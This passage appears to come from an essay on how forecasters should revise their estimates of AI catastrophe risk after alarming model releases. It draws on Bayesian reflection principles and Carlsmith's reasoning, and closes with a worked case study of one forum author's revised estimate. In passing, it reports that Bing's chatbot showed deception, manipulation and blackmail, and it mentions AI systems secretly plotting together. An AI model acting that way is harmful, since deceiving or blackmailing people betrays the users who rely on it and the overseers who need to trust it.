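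Christensen rejected the betting argument. In his view, a conflict between a person's earlier and later beliefs is no worse than a disagreement between two people. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because nobody could plan or draw inferences without some connection between present and later beliefs. She argues that a sure loss can reveal either that a person's beliefs contradict each other or merely that she doubts her own future judgment, and that the bets against someone who breaks Reflection reveal only the doubt. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) makes the related argument that a person who breaks Reflection but updates by Bayes's rule faces no sure loss unless one makes dubious assumptions about infallibility.

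For a forecaster, the most useful result of this debate is the amended principle that Briggs proposes. A person should obey Reflection in full only if she is certain that she will apply Bayes's rule to true evidence. Hardly anyone can be certain of that, so she should otherwise subtract the error she expects:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is the average amount by which *r* will exceed what the evidence supports, in the cases where she ends up at *r*. In one of Briggs's examples, an eloquent magician named Persi is about to tell a friend how a coin landed. There is a 90% chance that he knows and a 10% chance that he is guessing, so his report is right 95% of the time. The friend can tell that she will believe his report with certainty. D is therefore 5 points, and if she supposes now that she will later be certain of heads, she should put the chance of heads at 95%. With the flying drug, D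 equals the whole rise in belief, so supposing the later belief should not change the present one.

The same formula applies to the person in the GPT-6 example. She expects to put the risk at 50% if the model is scary smart, but suppose she also thinks there is a one in four chance that she would reach that number out of fright, when the evidence supported only 10%. D is then 0.25 × (50 − 10), or 10 points. Her conditional estimate should be 40%, which makes her overall estimate 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%, instead of 42%.

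Choosing D takes judgment. In the examples of the drug, the drinks and the forgotten dinner, the later self reasons worse or knows less, and the person can say how. The nervous flyer can compare her fear with the number of flights she has survived. Carlsmith expects his later self to know more about AI, so his D is small. A forecaster who was frightened by two earlier releases, and calmed down each time without learning anything reassuring, has some reason to choose a larger D.

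A forecaster's fright may have had a basis even if it fades. As Carlsmith remarks, people get used to things quickly, and a calm that comes from familiarity is no better informed than the alarm was. The reasons that remain after a month are more informative. If the forecaster can still state why the model should worry her, and the reason does not depend on how the demonstration looked or sounded, her fear probably had a basis.

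Some influences improve judgment and distort it at the same time. Briggs imagines an agnostic deciding whether to take a doctorate at a university where every professor thinks people may choose what to believe. The agnostic expects to leave 90% sure that God exists. That prediction should affect her belief now if the course would teach her to notice evidence she has been missing, but not if it would only lower her standards. Someone about to start a new job faces much the same problem, whether their new colleagues worry about AI or mostly don't.

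In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga counts people's past and future selves among the advisers who deserve some deference, but not complete deference. Maher denies that rationality requires Reflection, but argues that under suitable conditions it is irrational to carry out a change of opinion that violates it. Someone who foresees how ten drinks will affect his judgment has no reason to change his view of his driving, but he has good reason to arrange a lift home. A forecaster who expects a release to frighten them can likewise decide in advance to wait a few weeks before publishing a new risk estimate.

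### Evidence that nobody added up

A forecaster may also be right to become more worried for reasons that have little to do with the release. Carlsmith imagines someone whose risk estimate has risen a good deal over two years even though AI progress stayed on trend. This person worries that they reasoned badly, but they may have been responding to other evidence, such as the rest of the world starting to agree.

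Evidence of this kind can add up surprisingly fast. Going from 10% to 30% takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 3.9. Eight independent developments, each with a ratio of only 1.2, would raise a 10% estimate to 32%. Any one of them alone would raise a 10% estimate by less than two percentage points, so a forecaster could easily ignore them all.

She can check by listing what has happened since her last estimate, with dates, and giving each item a ratio. The list has to include good news. Three reassuring developments with a ratio of 0.8 each would bring her estimate from 32% back to just under 20%. She should keep the list through the year, which is much better than reconstructing it in an evening. A frightened person remembers alarming items more easily, and hindsight bias will make many of them seem more foreseeable than they were.

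Carlsmith was growing more worried about AI in the spring of 2023. Google had declared a "Code Red" over AI, and Microsoft's chief executive had announced that a race was starting. Bing's chatbot had shown deception, manipulation and blackmail. Programs such as Auto-GPT were appearing, and people were experimenting with AI agents on the internet. One hopeful sign was that the public was more sympathetic to concerns about AI than some pessimists had expected. Carlsmith thought this worry might be a reasonable response to all these developments, but suspected that he had mostly "been messing up", because people worried about AI had been describing races and strange, deceptive systems for years.

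### Changing an estimate by thinking

The tests so far assume that the forecaster has a probability for every proposition, including propositions about what she will think next year, but nobody does. Carlsmith illustrates this with a dialogue in which someone demands the probability that the next president will be a potato. The other person reluctantly says one in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. The questioner objects that the number has just risen ten-billionfold, which a good Bayesian would have thought almost impossible. But the second speaker never had worked-out beliefs about potatoes and the presidency. She was only trying to name a very small number, so the change doesn't show that she reacted badly to evidence.

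Carlsmith thinks that estimates of AI catastrophe are worth more than this, but are loose in some of the same ways. His own worry varies from day to day. On some days he cannot see how things could go well, and on others the story of AI systems secretly plotting together sounds too specific to be likely. Katja Grace suggested to him that a person may be able to hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so each day's number depends on which part comes to mind.

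If that is right, comparing one estimate from before a release with one from after it is a poor way to measure the release's effect. A forecaster who writes down 10%, 25%, 15%, 30% and 20% on five ordinary days averages 20%. If she then writes down 30% on release day, that is within her usual range and may have nothing to do with the release. The same 30% would need an explanation if it came from someone whose estimates ordinarily run from 9% to 11%.

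People can also have good reasons to change a probability without learning anything from outside. Someone asked whether 2,021 is prime might say 25%, then try some divisions and find that it is 43 × 47. Bayes's rule doesn't account for this kind of discovery, because it assumes a reasoner who already sees every consequence of her beliefs. The statistician I. J. Good called a probability that changes through thinking alone a "dynamic probability."

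In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms examines how much of the theory of learning still applies as he removes assumptions about the evidence. He starts from a theorem that Good published in 1967. According to the theorem, decision-makers who wait for free evidence before choosing will, by their own estimate, do at least as well on average as if they chose at once, and better if there is any chance that the evidence will affect the choice. Once Skyrms has removed enough assumptions, there may be no observation at all, only a person who is about to think a subject over and may have a sudden insight.

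The theorem still holds on one condition. If the person supposes that she will end up with a probability between, say, 20% and 30% for some proposition, her present probability for it, on that supposition, must also lie between 20% and 30%. This is Reflection stated for ranges, and Skyrms treats it as what it means to regard a coming change as learning. From it he derives that her present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to end up with, just as it does for outside evidence. His example of someone who could not expect to learn is a prisoner of the *Star Trek* villain Khan. Khan is about to put a worm in the prisoner's brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows.

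A forecaster cannot justify a predictable rise in her risk estimate by saying it came from further thought. If she expects that a weekend of carefully studying the arguments would leave her more worried on average, and she would trust the result, she should be more worried already. But very often a person has no expectation about which way further thought would move her estimate. In that case a rise is not a mistake, and she has to do the thinking to learn whether her estimate should change.

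It helps to examine the case for catastrophe before a release, because people who wait until a model has alarmed them will always examine it in that mood. A forecaster who spends half a day on the arguments in a quiet month has an estimate to compare with the 30% she feels on release day, and she may find that the reasons for concern were there all along.

### Admitting that the old number was wrong

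Carlsmith worries that respect for consistency could do harm. He imagines someone with Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% who later sees demonstrations of AI deception, laboratories run largely by AI and a new kind of drone, and is inclined to raise the estimate to 20%. This person remembers that a coherent forecaster would have given such a rise less than one chance in a million, and so settles on a lower number. Carlsmith thinks this person may be correcting the wrong estimate. The old one may have been far too low, and the person probably made it without carefully considering what later estimates might be.

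He advises learning from one's earlier self, who may have known something one has since forgotten, but learning more from the world. If the old estimate was wrong, he thinks it best to say "oops". He gives the same advice to people who are nearly certain of doom and then see signs of hope. He suspects that embarrassment and group loyalty stop more people from changing their minds than devotion to Bayes's rule does, and he asks others not to mock those who do.

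Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* gives this advice some philosophical support. He argues that, when we judge whether someone is rational, the relation between a person today and the same person last year is not importantly different from that between two people. On this view, a forecaster has no more reason to stick to her old estimate than to a colleague's. Hedden acknowledges that his thesis conflicts both with Reflection and with the usual requirement that people revise their old probabilities by Bayes's rule. Spohn (2023) takes nearly the opposite approach. He accepts that Reflection holds only under restrictions, and proposes pairing it with an equally strong backward-looking principle.

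Calling the previous estimate a mistake can become an excuse for any jump. For example, a forecaster might go from 5% to 12%, 25% and then 50% after three releases that she foresaw, saying each time that her previous number was wrong. A coherent forecaster who started at 5% should have given that climb at most a one-in-ten chance. She can reply that she was never coherent, but then no record of her estimates could count against her.

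The excuse is harder to abuse if the woman at 50% has to say what her mistake was. Carlsmith's was that he had never asked what his 5% implied about a world in which the dangerous systems exist. Anyone can check that error with arithmetic, however frightened or calm they are, and he can correct it only once. If she has made the same correction three times, she needs to explain why the first two were too small. If she expects to make a fourth and would endorse it, she should make it now.

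A flaw in a forecaster's method will usually affect other estimates too. Someone who underestimated the risk of AI catastrophe because it felt unreal has probably underestimated other unfamiliar possibilities, including some welcome ones, and should revise those as well. If a forecaster only ever corrects the risk of catastrophe, and only in the week after a release, fright is a more likely explanation than a flawed method.

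### From 2.76% to 17.42%

One forum author has published enough of their calculations to test these distinctions on a real case. In June 2025 the author gave probabilities to a series of claims that would each make AI catastrophe less likely, and combined them into an "inside view" risk of 30.63%. The author then multiplied this by three factors: 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk was tiny, and 0.6 because AI developers and officials did not seem alarmed. The result was 2.76%. Just over a year later the author quoted the earlier inside view as 37.5% and the earlier result as 3.38%, and raised them to 42.22% and 17.42%.

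The new method drops two of the factors and averages the superforecasters' median of 0.88% (weighted 60%) with the inside view (weighted 40%). The author attributes most of the rise to this change rather than to new evidence. Applying both methods to each inside view shows how much the change in method matters.

| Inside view | Result by the 2025 method | Result by the 2026 method |
|---|---|---|
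| 30.63% (June 2025) | 2.76% | 12.8% |
| 37.5% (2025, as later quoted) | 3.38% | 15.5% |
| 42.22% (2026) | 3.8% | 17.42% |

The change of method alone raises the 3.38% estimate by about 12 points. The past year's change in the inside view adds less than half a point under the old method and about two points under the new one. The author's account of the rise is therefore arithmetically correct.

The old method also had faults that the author could have found in 2025, which fits the diagnosis that the estimate left out something already known. The three factors multiply to 0.09, so the final estimate could never exceed 9%, even if the inside view put the probability of doom at 100%. A reader pointed this out in the comments. Another, a self-described government official, advised ignoring the officials' silence altogether, and the author now calls that part of the argument naive. The author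 also noted in the first post that failed predictions of doom are weak evidence, because nobody would be alive to record a successful one, but still applied the factor of 0.75.

(The factors also contain a technical slip, since a likelihood ratio multiplies the odds and not the probability. Correcting it would have changed the 2.76% only to about 3.8%.)

But some of the changes in method were responses to new evidence. The author trusts superforecasters less partly because they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and it did so a month after the first post. The author also stopped treating insiders as calm because they no longer were. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help slow the pace of development. A forecaster who treats such changes only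 as corrections to method will underestimate how much of the change in the estimate came from events, and may count those events again later.

Fear seems to have played little part in the revision. It came after a year, and the author had also found a reason for hope that someone who was merely scared would probably not have looked for. The year's incidents had led companies and officials to respond, so the author raised the probability that people could identify and stop a misaligned system from 20% to 30%.

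Feeling may have influenced the first estimate more. Before calculating anything, the author believed the risk was between 1% and 5%, and later recalled that the inside view had seemed "far too high". The three factors brought the estimate back into the range that had felt right. Carlsmith describes this gap between reasoned and felt belief, and here the felt number determined how large the corrections were.

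Showing that 2.76% was badly founded does not show that 17.42% is right. The author calls the 60% weight on the superforecasters largely arbitrary. A weight of 80%, which the author says was roughly last year's, would give an estimate of 9.1%, and a weight of 40% would give 25.7%. The question has also changed. The 2025 estimate was for catastrophe by 2040, while the superforecasters' 0.88% is for 2050 and counts any AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The longer period and milder outcome would both raise an estimate even if nobody had changed their mind.
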